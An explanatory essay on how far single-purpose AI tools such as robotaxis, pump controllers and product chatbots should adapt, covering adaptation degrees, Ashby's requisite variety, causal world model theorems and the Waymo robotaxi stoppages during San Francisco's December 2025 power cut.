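# How far narrow AI tools should adapt, and how they are kept to their purpose

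## What is a bounded-purpose AI tool, and what does it mean for it to adapt?

A bounded-purpose AI tool is an AI system built or deployed for one stated job, whatever else it could do. Examples include a driverless taxi that serves a single city, hospital software that looks for tumours in one kind of scan, and a company chatbot that answers questions about one product. The job can stay the same for years while roadworks close streets, the hospital buys a new scanner, or the company revises the product. Nobody can list all such changes in advance, so the tool needs some adaptive competence, the ability to keep doing the job well when conditions differ from those its designers planned for.

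However, the more a tool's behaviour can change after its release, the less the results of pre-release tests apply to it. A tool with more freedom to change may also be harder to keep to its purpose. Designers therefore have to decide how much adaptation to allow and of what kind. To do that, they need to distinguish several properties that people tend to conflate when they call a tool "narrow" or "general".

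### Purpose, scope, capability and autonomy

A tool's purpose is its job. Its scope is the set of inputs, actions and conditions its makers intend it for. Two taxi companies may give their driverless cars the same purpose, carrying passengers across town, but different scopes, because only one lets its cars drive in snow. Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone has a use for it.

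The difference between scope and capability is most visible in products that run on general language models, programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text to produce text of almost any kind. Suppose an internet provider gives such a model the manual for one router and instructs it to help customers with that router and nothing else. The assistant's scope is narrow, but its capability is as broad as before, because the provider has not changed the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does). It can still write a sonnet or a tax plan, so the provider needs some measure to keep it on the subject of routers. A chess engine also has a narrow scope, but it needs no such measure because it can only play chess.

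An AI agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as something designers choose. It sets out five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In its example, the same model, with the same tools on the same computer, is asked at each level to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI. At the first level, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the work, consulting the user on preferences and expert knowledge. An agent with low capability can also have high autonomy. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can process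 figures in the background all day, unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers organisations a procedure that rates what an agent can do on one scale and the autonomy its owner allows it on another. The capability score informs how much autonomy the owner allows but does not determine it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score real systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, including autonomy and generality, the breadth of tasks a system can handle. They give Waymo's driverless car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets 2 and 3, and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 and 1. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and by autonomy they mean a capacity to act without outside direction, whereas Feng and colleagues mean a design choice. Still, Waymo's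 car is the most autonomous system they profile and has a single bounded job, which counts against treating autonomy as a by-product of general ability. Yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field's criteria and measures.

### Listed conditions and actual ones

Engineers who build driverless cars write down much of the scope as an operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which they have designed the system to operate, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The draft rules required makers to describe geographic limits, types of road, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global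 Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Such a list sets the limits of the scope but doesn't specify every situation within them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which applies the idea to AI systems in general, acknowledges that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation and says testers should cover the essential ones. A car on a dry road in daylight, well under the speed limit, may still come upon a mattress in its lane. A good part of the adaptation a tool needs is to situations like this, which fall within its scope but which no one wrote down.

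Operating conditions are harder to list for software that doesn't deal with roads and weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes an operational design domain for all AI systems, with the application as one of its headings. It argues that a general model has too many uses for anyone to assess its risks all at once, so each intended use should be assessed separately.

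The EU's AI Act uses a related term, "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives this definition, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the Act's 2026 amendments left it unchanged. A provider's legal duties depend on the intended purpose. Because the provider's documents determine that purpose, regardless of what the underlying model could do, the router assistant can have a narrow intended purpose while running on a general-purpose model.

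Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train a system and the data it receives in use. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) distinguishes four kinds, all of which can affect the tumour-finding software. In covariate shift, the images change but the tumours do not, as when a new scanner produces grainier images. In label shift, tumours become more common because the hospital begins to take sicker patients. In concept drift, doctors revise the criteria for malignancy, so the same image now needs a different answer. In adversarial shift, someone deliberately alters an image to make the software fail.

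A shift can happen within a tool's operational design domain. A car maker may approve its car for rain at night, for example, even though the training data includes very little of it. This is arguably worse than a shift outside the domain, because everyone concerned believes the car can handle the conditions.

### Five degrees of adaptation

Suppose a controller runs a pump that lifts water from a well to a village tank. The village uses 120 cubic metres a day, and the pump delivers 20 an hour. The controller's job is always to keep the tank from running dry or overflowing. It could do that job with any of five degrees of adaptation, which differ in how much of its behaviour can still change after release.

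With a fixed response, the designers choose an output in advance for each input they expect. The controller runs the pump from ten at night until four in the morning, because six hours at 20 cubic metres an hour supply the 120 used each day. Once wear cuts the pump's output to 16 cubic metres an hour, the same six hours supply only 96. The tank then loses 24 cubic metres a day, and a reserve of 120 runs out in five days.

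A robust policy is also one unchanging rule, chosen to work acceptably over a range of conditions. The controller now reads the water level, starts the pump when the tank is half empty and stops it when the tank is full. The worn pump runs for seven and a half hours a day instead of six, and the village's water supply is unaffected. The controller responds to wear, a dry summer and a holiday crowd in the same way, without identifying the cause. The drawback is that the designers must set the starting level high enough for the worst case in their range, so on ordinary days the tank holds more water in reserve than it needs.

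In-episode adaptation means changing behaviour in response to what the tool has just observed, while the model's weights stay frozen. An episode is one continuous stretch of work, such as a day for the pump or a single conversation for the router assistant. A pump controller that adapts this way compares how fast the level rose over the past hour with the expected rate, estimates that the pump is delivering only 16 cubic metres, and starts it earlier to be ready for the morning peak. If the level reading does not change for an hour while the pump runs, the controller treats the sensor as stuck and returns to a timetable. It starts afresh the next day with the same weights. The router assistant adapts this way when a customer mentions an amber light and it bases its next question on that.

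The border between a robust policy and in-episode adaptation is partly a convention, because the function *f* that chooses the action is fixed in both. A robust policy computes its action *a* from the present readings *o*, so *a = f(o)*. In-episode adaptation also uses the history *h* of readings since the episode began, so *a = f(o, h)*. Testers must then try sequences of readings, which vastly outnumber single readings.

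Post-deployment learning changes *f* itself by updating the model's weights while the tool is in use. Each night the controller refits its forecast of the village's demand to the latest readings, and after a year the forecast accounts for the harvest, the school holidays and the new dairy. By then, the controller's weights differ from those its makers tested. If a faulty meter supplied bad figures in March, those have affected the weights too.

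In open-ended learning, the system or its training process keeps generating new tasks or goals, with no fixed end point. A pump controller that learned this way might vary the pressure to see what happens, learn to locate leaks from the results, move on to predicting electricity prices, and then set itself another problem. Some of this could help keep the tank full, but that job doesn't determine when the learning should stop.

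### Skill and the ability to acquire it

An AI tool can cope well with change without continuing to learn. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) traces the opposite assumption to two uses of the word "intelligent". People call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for being competent. This double meaning does little harm when applied to humans, because their learning and competence are closely linked. But an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, since each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. In reinforcement learning, Drexler's example, rewards for good results shape a system's behaviour during training, but the finished system works without receiving any.

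A tool can therefore improve over the years even if no copy of it learns in use. The pump's manufacturer could collect readings from a thousand villages, train a better controller at headquarters, test it, and send it out as an upgrade. Drexler expects this to work better than self-modification in many practical applications because it pools the experience of many copies. This is part of a larger argument that bounded services are enough.

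The distinction shows that designers can separate competence from learning, but how well a frozen version works between upgrades depends on the job. In-episode adaptation blurs the line somewhat. A language model with frozen weights can take a new product name or rule from a conversation and apply it a minute later. This looks much like learning, but the weights retain none of it when the conversation ends.

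Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes a related distinction between skill at a task and the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. A person who plays chess well has shown a general capacity to learn, but a chess program has not, because its developers can give it almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For a bounded job, Chollet accepts that measuring skill is appropriate if the task as first specified is all that anyone wants from the system. Measuring skill is not enough once the system has to handle situations its creator did not plan for.

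Chollet grades that ability in four levels:

- No generalisation, where nothing is uncertain. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position is at this level.
- Local generalisation, or robustness: handling new examples of a known kind within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, as when a classifier sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs.
- Broad generalisation, or flexibility: handling a whole category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered.
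- Extreme generalisation: handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything that came before. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were biological, humans above all.

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers as well. When the village pump wears out at the expected rate, the condition may be new to the controller, but its designers have seen it before and could build in a response. When a flood fills the well with silt and nobody at the company considered silt, the controller has no built-in response.

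Chollet's levels describe how broadly a system generalises, whereas the five degrees describe the mechanism by which it adapts, and the two do not match one to one. A frozen policy might generalise broadly if it was trained on a wide enough range of situations, while a pump controller that refits its weights every night may never get beyond local generalisation.

### Narrowness as dependence on people

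Most writers call a system narrow when it handles few tasks. Kriuk's monograph proposes defining narrowness by who does the adapting, regardless of the number of tasks. Under this definition, a system is narrow if people must rewrite its prompt (the instructions it works under), retrain it or rebuild it whenever its context changes in a way that calls for different behaviour.

By this standard, how narrow a tool is doesn't depend on how capable it is. Many foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt to different uses, count as narrow. The internet provider's assistant is narrow because someone has to rewrite its instructions when the provider brings out a new router, even though the underlying model can also write poetry. The pump controller counts as less narrow because it refits its own forecast, although it only pumps water.

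Kriuk also measures adaptivity as α = (1 − *h*/*h*max) × ρ, where *h* is the number of settings that people must choose for a new task, *h*max is the number that a hand-tuned specialist system would need, and ρ is performance as a share of the specialist's. If installers choose 2 settings at each new village where a hand-tuned controller needs 20, and the pump then runs 95% as well, α is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Kriuk admits that the index is crude, but it is useful because it counts human work. Test scores alone can make a model look much more self-sufficient than it is if, for example, five engineers must retrain it every quarter.

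This definition of narrowness has problems. Taken strictly, it excludes any system that makes even one adjustment by itself, so only Kriuk's other version, in which narrowness is a matter of degree, is workable. It is also unclear whether a customer who tells the assistant about a new router is adapting it from outside or merely using it. A more serious problem for bounded tools is that the definition treats every human intervention as a shortcoming. An engineer who rewrites the assistant's instructions can also check that they still fit the job, and letting the system rewrite its own instructions would remove that check. Kriuk in fact lists predictable, auditable behaviour among the real strengths of narrow systems. It seems better to use "narrow" to describe scope and leave designers to decide who does the adapting.

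### The design problem

For a tool with one job and a standard of acceptable performance, a designer has to decide how much the tool may adapt, under which conditions it must still meet the standard, and what limits to place on its actions and on what may change inside it. The limits have to cover what happens when conditions fall outside those the designer listed.

A complete answer for the village pump might be as follows. The controller adapts within the day, but its weights stay frozen. It must keep the village supplied whenever demand is between 60 and 200 cubic metres a day and the pump delivers at least 14 cubic metres an hour. It may change only the hours of pumping. If its readings contradict one another, a plain float switch takes over the pump and the operator gets a call.

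## How much must a tool adapt to do one fixed job?

The village pump controller needs only two actions, on and off. A driverless taxi also has one unchanging job, yet it needs many combinations of steering, braking and waiting. A designer therefore can't tell from the purpose alone how much adaptation to build in. That depends on how widely conditions vary and how far the result can deviate and still be acceptable. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, offers a way to count the responses a tool needs. More recent theorems concern what information about causes and effects the tool needs to choose the right response.

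### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) considered a regulator that responds to disturbances, where the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome. The outcomes can be set out in a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that gives the same response to two different disturbances gets two different outcomes.

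The law then follows by counting. Let *d* be the number of disturbances, *r* the number of responses and *e* the number of outcomes that still occur under the best possible choices. Each response can turn at most one disturbance into any given outcome, so *r* responses can bring at most *r × e* disturbances to those *e* outcomes. Every disturbance must lead to one of them, so *r × e* ≥ *d*, or *e* ≥ *d/r*. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, at least 100 outcomes remain. The regulator would need 1,000 responses to hold the outcome to a single value. This is the best case, because it assumes that the regulator sees each disturbance before acting and always chooses the best response.

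In its logarithmic form, the law uses subtraction instead of division: log *e* ≥ log *d* − log *r*. Variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, measured in bits when the base is 2. A thousand disturbances have 9.97 bits of variety and ten responses have 3.32, so the outcomes must have at least 6.64 bits, which is again 100 possibilities.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. The extra term, K, is buffering, which reduces variety by a constant amount without any response from the regulator. The village tank is a buffer, because the pump would have to match every change in demand if it fed the taps directly, and the tank absorbs most of those changes. According to the page, a controller can need fewer actions than there are disturbances, contrary to a popular version of the law that omits K. Its example is a bacterium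 that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

The pump controller also has the advantage of acting repeatedly. Choosing between on and off each hour gives it 2²⁴ possible daily schedules, or nearly 17 million. Applying the law to a tool that acts over time requires counting sequences of actions, because counting only single actions would make the tool look much less capable than it is.

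Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth may miss options. The label seems right, since the law is arithmetic and holds only as far as the assumption about columns does. Many jobs break that assumption. The pump controller's rule of stopping when the tank is full, for example, handles countless disturbances with one response. A job may also accept many outcomes. Customers can describe an amber light on a router in a thousand ways, and one answer will serve nearly all of them. A designer therefore needs only the smallest set of responses that includes an acceptable one for every disturbance, and this set can be far smaller than the number of disturbances.

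A tool needs a way to select the right response to each disturbance, as well as enough responses to choose from. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* describes an extension by Aulin that accounts for this: H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K. Here H is entropy, which measures variety when some possibilities are more likely than others, and H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. If the regulator always makes the same response to the same disturbance, H(R|D) is zero and the formula reduces to the original law. If it picks responses without regard to the disturbance, H(R|D) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and ten responses reduce the variety of outcomes no more than one would.

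### Adding responses or cutting disturbances

Suppose a tool has 10 responses to 1,000 possible disturbances, and its job allows only 10 outcomes. The designer can raise the number of responses to 100 or keep out 900 of the disturbances. Either change lowers the ratio of disturbances to responses, *d/r*, to 10. Similarly, a taxi company can train its cars to drive in snow or keep them in the garage when it snows. To this extent, adapting a tool and restricting its scope are substitutes, and a designer can choose whichever is cheaper or easier to test.

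Restricting where and when a tool operates can only partly replace adaptation. Keeping self-driving taxis off the road in snow loses fares, and passengers may need a taxi most on a snowy night. Restriction also works only against disturbances that somebody can recognise in time. A company can check the forecast for snow, but it can't predict a mattress in the road, so the car has to deal with that itself. Buffering can also reduce the need to adapt, since a car that leaves a longer gap needs fewer distinct reactions to the way the vehicle ahead brakes.

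Principia Cybernetica Web draws a different lesson from the law. It recommends always maximising a system's internal variety, because the perturbations the system may face are unlimited. This may be good advice for an organism that can't choose its surroundings, but it is weaker advice for a bounded-purpose tool. Designers can limit what reaches the tool, and each extra response they add needs testing because an untested one may cause a bad outcome of its own.

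### A fixed setting against a measurement

Control engineers distinguish robust control, which uses a robust policy, from adaptive control, which estimates the unknown condition and adjusts to it. A valve that should release 1 litre illustrates what each can achieve. It releases *y = b × u* litres, where *u* is the number of seconds it stays open and *b* is its flow in litres per second. The designers know only that *b* is between 0.5 and 2.

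A robust controller opens the valve for the same time whatever *b* is, and its error is |*bu* − 1|. The output falls short by 1 − 0.5*u* if *b* is 0.5 and overshoots by 2*u* − 1 if *b* is 2. A longer opening reduces the shortfall but increases the overshoot, so the worst error is smallest when the two are equal. Solving 1 − 0.5*u* = 2*u* − 1 gives *u* = 0.8 and a worst error of 0.6. At that setting, the valve could release anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 litres.

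An adaptive controller can also start with 0.8, so its first dose is no worse than the robust controller's. It then measures the output and divides by 0.8 to find *b*. If 1.6 litres came out, *b* is 2 and the valve should open for half a second next time. Every later dose is exact as long as the measurement contains no noise and *b* stays the same.

The designers could instead buy better valves, with *b* guaranteed to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The best fixed setting is then 1, which requires no measurement and has a worst error of 0.1. If the job allows an error of 0.1, the tool no longer needs to adapt, because its conditions vary less.

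In general, the worst error of the best fixed setting is (*b*high − *b*low)/(*b*high + *b*low). If the allowed error is 0.1, one setting is enough when the highest possible flow is at most 1.22 times the lowest. For flows between 0.5 and 2, that ratio is 4, so the controller needs more than one setting, but it still doesn't need to know *b* exactly. Seven settings are enough if each covers a stretch of the range with a ratio of 1.22, because 1.22⁷ is slightly more than 4. If the supplier can promise a flow between 1 and 2, four settings are enough. Again, the designer can either add responses or narrow the range.

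Adaptation can increase the error when the measurement is poor. Suppose *b* is 0.9, on one of the better valves, and the meter reads 0.8 litres after a one-second trial. A controller that uses this reading opens the valve for 1.25 seconds and releases 1.125 litres. Its error of 0.125 is larger than any the fixed setting could have produced. A better design would reject the reading, because no valve in the batch has a flow of 0.8. Adaptation can also fail if the valve changes between measurements. If a controller has measured *b* as 2 and set *u* to 0.5, and the valve then clogs until *b* is 0.5, the next dose is 0.25 litres. The error of 0.75 exceeds the robust controller's worst case.

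Real tools usually face many unknowns at once. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a delivery rover developed in cities with mild weather. Elsewhere, friction, visibility or mechanical stress may differ, and a conventional planner can't identify which of them has changed. Their theoretical framework jointly estimates the rover's current situation and what has changed in the environment, and updates this estimate after each observation. They prove that the value of a plan, as a function of the joint estimate, keeps the mathematical shape that standard planning methods depend on.

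Observations don't always show which change occurred. In another of their examples, two different alterations to a fair coin both make one side come up three-quarters of the time, so no one can tell from the tosses which alteration was made. For a tool with one job, this matters only if the two changes call for different actions.

### Adaptation and causal models

An observer can learn about the valve from an adaptive controller's settings. If the controller chooses *u* = 0.5 and the observer knows that it always hits the target, then *b* must be 2. If the controller guarantees only an error of at most 0.1, *b* must lie between 1.8 and 2.2. With an allowed error of 0.6, however, the controller can choose 0.8 every time, and the observer learns nothing new. To perform well across varied conditions, a tool must change its behaviour with those conditions, so its behaviour carries information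 about them.

Researchers have long tried to turn this idea into a theorem. People often cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator must have a deterministic policy. Taking the same action in every state is such a policy, so by that standard the fixed setting of 0.8 would count as a model of the valve.

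Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that if an agent performs well enough under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policies contain an approximate causal model of that environment. This model records which variables influence which others and how strongly, so it can predict the effects of outside changes.

The hospital's tumour-finding software shows why correlations are not enough. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the scans of 80% of patients with a tumour and 10% of those without. If 10% of patients have tumours, the probability that a patient with the shadow has one is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47. If the hospital then starts taking sicker patients and the tumour rate rises to 30%, the probability becomes 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07) = 0.77, so software that reports the likelier condition has to change its answer. Software designed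 on the basis that tumours cause shadows will do this, because it keeps the 80% and 10% figures fixed while the tumour rate changes. Software built as if shadows caused tumours would keep the probability at 0.47 and still report no tumour. The original training data fit both assumptions equally well.

In the theorem, regret is the amount by which an agent's expected utility, its average score on the job, falls short of the best possible, written as δ = E\*[U] − E[U]. If the hospital's software is right on 92% of scans and the best possible software would be right on 95%, the regret is 0.03. An intervention is an outside change to the way a variable gets its value. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as fixing it at one value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. They also allow mixtures, in which each of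 several interventions occurs with a certain probability.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, its policies determine a causal model of the environment. The model's probabilities are exact when δ is zero, and their errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. The model may lack some weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with small regret.

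These results rest on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't influence any variable that in turn influences the utility. Reading a scan meets this condition, because the diagnosis doesn't alter whether the patient has a tumour. Steering a car doesn't.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables. Where one is, the agent can ignore all changes.
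- Each variable has a finite number of values, and the set of variables includes every common cause of two others. The agent needn't observe them all.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. This makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs here it also needs when it has to detect the change for itself.
- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of exceptions, such as those in which a variable affects only the spread of the utility and never its average.

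### Recovering the model from an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) work through a numerical example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, and its numbers also suit the village. Each day, a forecaster predicts whether demand for water will be high or low, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The probability of low demand is 0.7 on days without a market and 0.1 on market days. An observer knows the scoring rule but not these probabilities.

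The observer asks for a forecast under a mixture of two interventions. With probability *q*, the village cancels the market and nobody forces demand. Otherwise, someone opens a hydrant and forces demand to be high. The chance of low demand is then 0.7*q*, so the best forecast is "low" if 0.7*q* exceeds 0.5 and "high" if it doesn't. As the observer raises *q* from 0 to 1, the forecast switches at *q* = 5/7. The observer can divide 0.5 by 5/7 to get 0.7, the hidden probability that demand is low when the market is cancelled.

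The observer repeats this with the market open, this time using forced low demand as the alternative. The forecast switches at *q* = 5/9, so demand on market days is high with probability 0.9 and low with probability 0.1. Because the chance of low demand differs between the two cases, the market must influence demand. The observer has learned this causal link and its strength from the forecasts alone.

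If the forecaster is imperfect, the point where its forecast switches gives a less precise estimate of the hidden probability. If its regret may be as high as 0.05, the forecast could change anywhere between *q* = 0.68 and *q* = 0.75, and the observer can conclude only that the hidden probability lies between about 0.67 and 0.74. The observer would miss a link too weak to be detected with this margin of error.

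The procedure then works backwards from the causes of the utility to the causes of those causes. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives this as the intuition behind the theorem. To keep the utility high under every perturbation, an agent has to account for how each upstream variable affects the next. Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and recovered causal structure from the agents' policies.

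The theorem concerns information and implies nothing about how a tool works inside. A long list that pairs every intervention with the correct forecast would satisfy the theorem. So would a forecaster whose designers had worked out the market's effect and written it into the program. A tool that adapts widely therefore needn't reason about causes while it works, but somebody or something must have obtained the causal knowledge beforehand.

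### What a narrow tool has to model

The model covers only the utility's ancestors, the variables that influence it directly or through others. In a diagram with six environmental variables, Richens and Everitt show that a robust agent must have learned about five. It can ignore the sixth, which doesn't affect the utility. The agent never observes one of the five, but a change in that variable can still alter which decision is best. Another matters only as a sign of something else. The things that affect a tool's job are therefore a better guide to what it needs to model than its list of sensors.

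For the village forecaster, that list might contain the market, the weather, the harvest and the school holidays. The theorem does not require it to model chess, medicine or the price of copper, however widely it adapts. Adapting to many conditions is therefore different from knowing about many subjects.

Driving is a harder case because the causes of what happens on a trip go back so far. Whether a trip ends safely may depend on whether a child runs out from behind a parked van. That depends on whether school has just finished, which depends on the timetable, which may depend on the council's budget and therefore on the last election. If a designer traced every cause, the causal diagram would include most of the city's life, and a self-driving taxi would seem to need a model of local politics.

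Distant causes, however, act through nearer ones. Once the car's cameras show the child, knowing about the election doesn't help the car decide what to do. If the car observed everything that affects the utility apart from its own decision, one fixed rule from observations to actions would be best under every distribution. The second assumption on the list would then fail, and the theorem would not require a causal model. Better sensors can therefore replace causal knowledge to some degree.

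Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without the correct causal graph of an environment, using matched data. The graph had no direct effect on errors in unfamiliar conditions when the models could observe the whole environment, but it limited the spread of errors when they could observe only part of it. This shows when it helps to supply a graph explicitly, a narrower question than whether a competent model contains one implicitly.

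A car's sensors can't detect what is behind a van, so the car needs an estimate of what may be there. Its designers can still leave an election out of the model if it affects only the school timetable. They must include school holidays, because these change both the number of children on the pavement and the density of traffic, and the theorem requires all such common causes. The required standard of performance also limits how detailed the model must be. Ignoring a cause that would change the car's speed very slightly on one trip in a million adds almost nothing to the car's regret, so an approximate model may omit it.

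Restricting where a taxi operates should further reduce the causal knowledge it needs. The theorem assumes an agent is robust to every mixture of local interventions on every variable, which is more than any taxi achieves or any taxi company needs. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of changes would still have some causal knowledge, but a less complete model. They haven't proved how much less complete, so a company can't calculate how much less its cars need to learn if it keeps them in one city or out of the snow.

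Driving still requires a broad model. It has to cover how pedestrians, cyclists and road workers behave, what a police officer's wave means, and how ice forms on a bridge. Though much broader than the model the pump needs, it is still far from a model of everything. The part of the world that matters to one job may be small enough to learn in advance, even if, as some advocates of continual learning argue, the whole world is not. The harder problem is deciding which variables belong in that part, since designers can overlook one.

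### Tools whose actions change their surroundings

Driving also violates the assumption that decisions don't affect the environment. A car that changes lane alters the traffic it then drives through, and a pump that runs for an hour changes the level it reads next. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) call an agent's influence on its environment "mediation". In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, they proved that adaptive agents must have learned a causal model in such cases too. They also extended the result to sequences of decisions made with incomplete observations, which is closer to driving.

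The extension has its own conditions. In the workshop paper with the forecasting numbers, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. Their method therefore can't reveal what a car has learned about the immediate effects of its own braking, which an inspector might particularly want to check. It also requires perfectly optimal policies, and the paper describes bounded regret as work in progress. No actual car drives optimally, so the theorem is better evidence of the kind of knowledge adaptation requires than of what any particular car's software contains.

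The workshop paper also warns about changing seasons. Switching on a farm's irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. An observer who applied the method to two consecutive rainy days would conclude that irrigation and soil moisture are independent, which is false for half the year. A tool for this farm needs the season in its model, or separate models for different times of year.

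Extraction is also slow, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 20 yes-or-no variables, one term in the running-time formula already exceeds a trillion. An inspector couldn't extract a full model of city driving from a car's policies this way, even if they contained one.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues study a related case, in which an agent pursues many goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action are fixed. A goal may have several steps, such as repairing a machine in a set order or else finding an engineer, and its depth *n* is the number of steps. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's probability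 of achieving it.

They prove that the policy of such an agent determines a world model, meaning here an estimate of each transition probability *P*. The estimate's error is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 at a depth *n* of 50 and 0.03 at a depth of 500. An observer can extract the model by offering the agent either-or goals and noting which alternative it pursues, since the choice indicates which is more likely to succeed.

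The researchers tested a simplified version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The result doesn't apply to every tool. The researchers also show that an agent needs no such world model if all its goals must be met by its first action. Software that classifies one scan at a time is close to that case. A warehouse robot that only moves boxes may not be, because its owner may send it through long sequences of places in any order. The proof requires good performance on only a small set of simple goals, so the result could still apply to a robot with a narrow purpose. The theorem doesn't cover environments that the agent observes only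 partly, and it doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

Richens and colleagues combine this theorem with the earlier one and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than pursuing new goals does. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each next state is. But if two features of a state always change together, the agent can't tell from those probabilities which one causes the other. It doesn't need to know until something outside alters one of them. So the warehouse robot may carry out many different orders in an unchanging building without learning facts that a taxi needs to do one job in a changing city.

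## How do narrow tools fail in conditions nobody planned for?

A narrow tool can be extremely good at its job and still fail when conditions change. This can happen in at least four ways. A familiar event may happen on a scale the designers didn't plan for. The tool may not recognise a condition, or may recognise it and respond badly. A person, such as a police officer directing traffic, may override the usual rules. An opponent may search for the tool's weaknesses.

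Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in 13 areas of the United States, provides examples of the first three. It appears so often here partly because its failures are unusually well documented, since it must report safety defects to a federal regulator with dates and counts.

### A familiar event on an unfamiliar scale

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city.

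Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. A car may also request confirmation from a person before it proceeds. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But so many cars requested confirmation in a short time that some had to wait for an answer. In videos that Fortune describes, cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking and didn't cross. Others stopped in the middle of an intersection, and drivers swerved around them. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars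 first.

A sound procedure can break down this way when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests an hour. If 50 arrive each hour, cars rarely wait long. If 90 arrive, the queue grows by 30 an hour, and after two hours a car that joins it waits a full hour for an answer. Meanwhile, it may be standing in an intersection, creating an awkward situation for the next car, which may then send its own request.

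A test of one car at one dark traffic signal would not have revealed any of this, because each car could ask a person for help, but the whole fleet shared a limited number of people. Stanford CIS similarly argues that remote assistance may struggle with gridlock if it treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

As the power cut continued, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards, it began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross intersections where the traffic lights were out more decisively. It also began revising the confirmation procedure to suit a larger fleet, and promised better emergency plans and updated training for police and firefighters.

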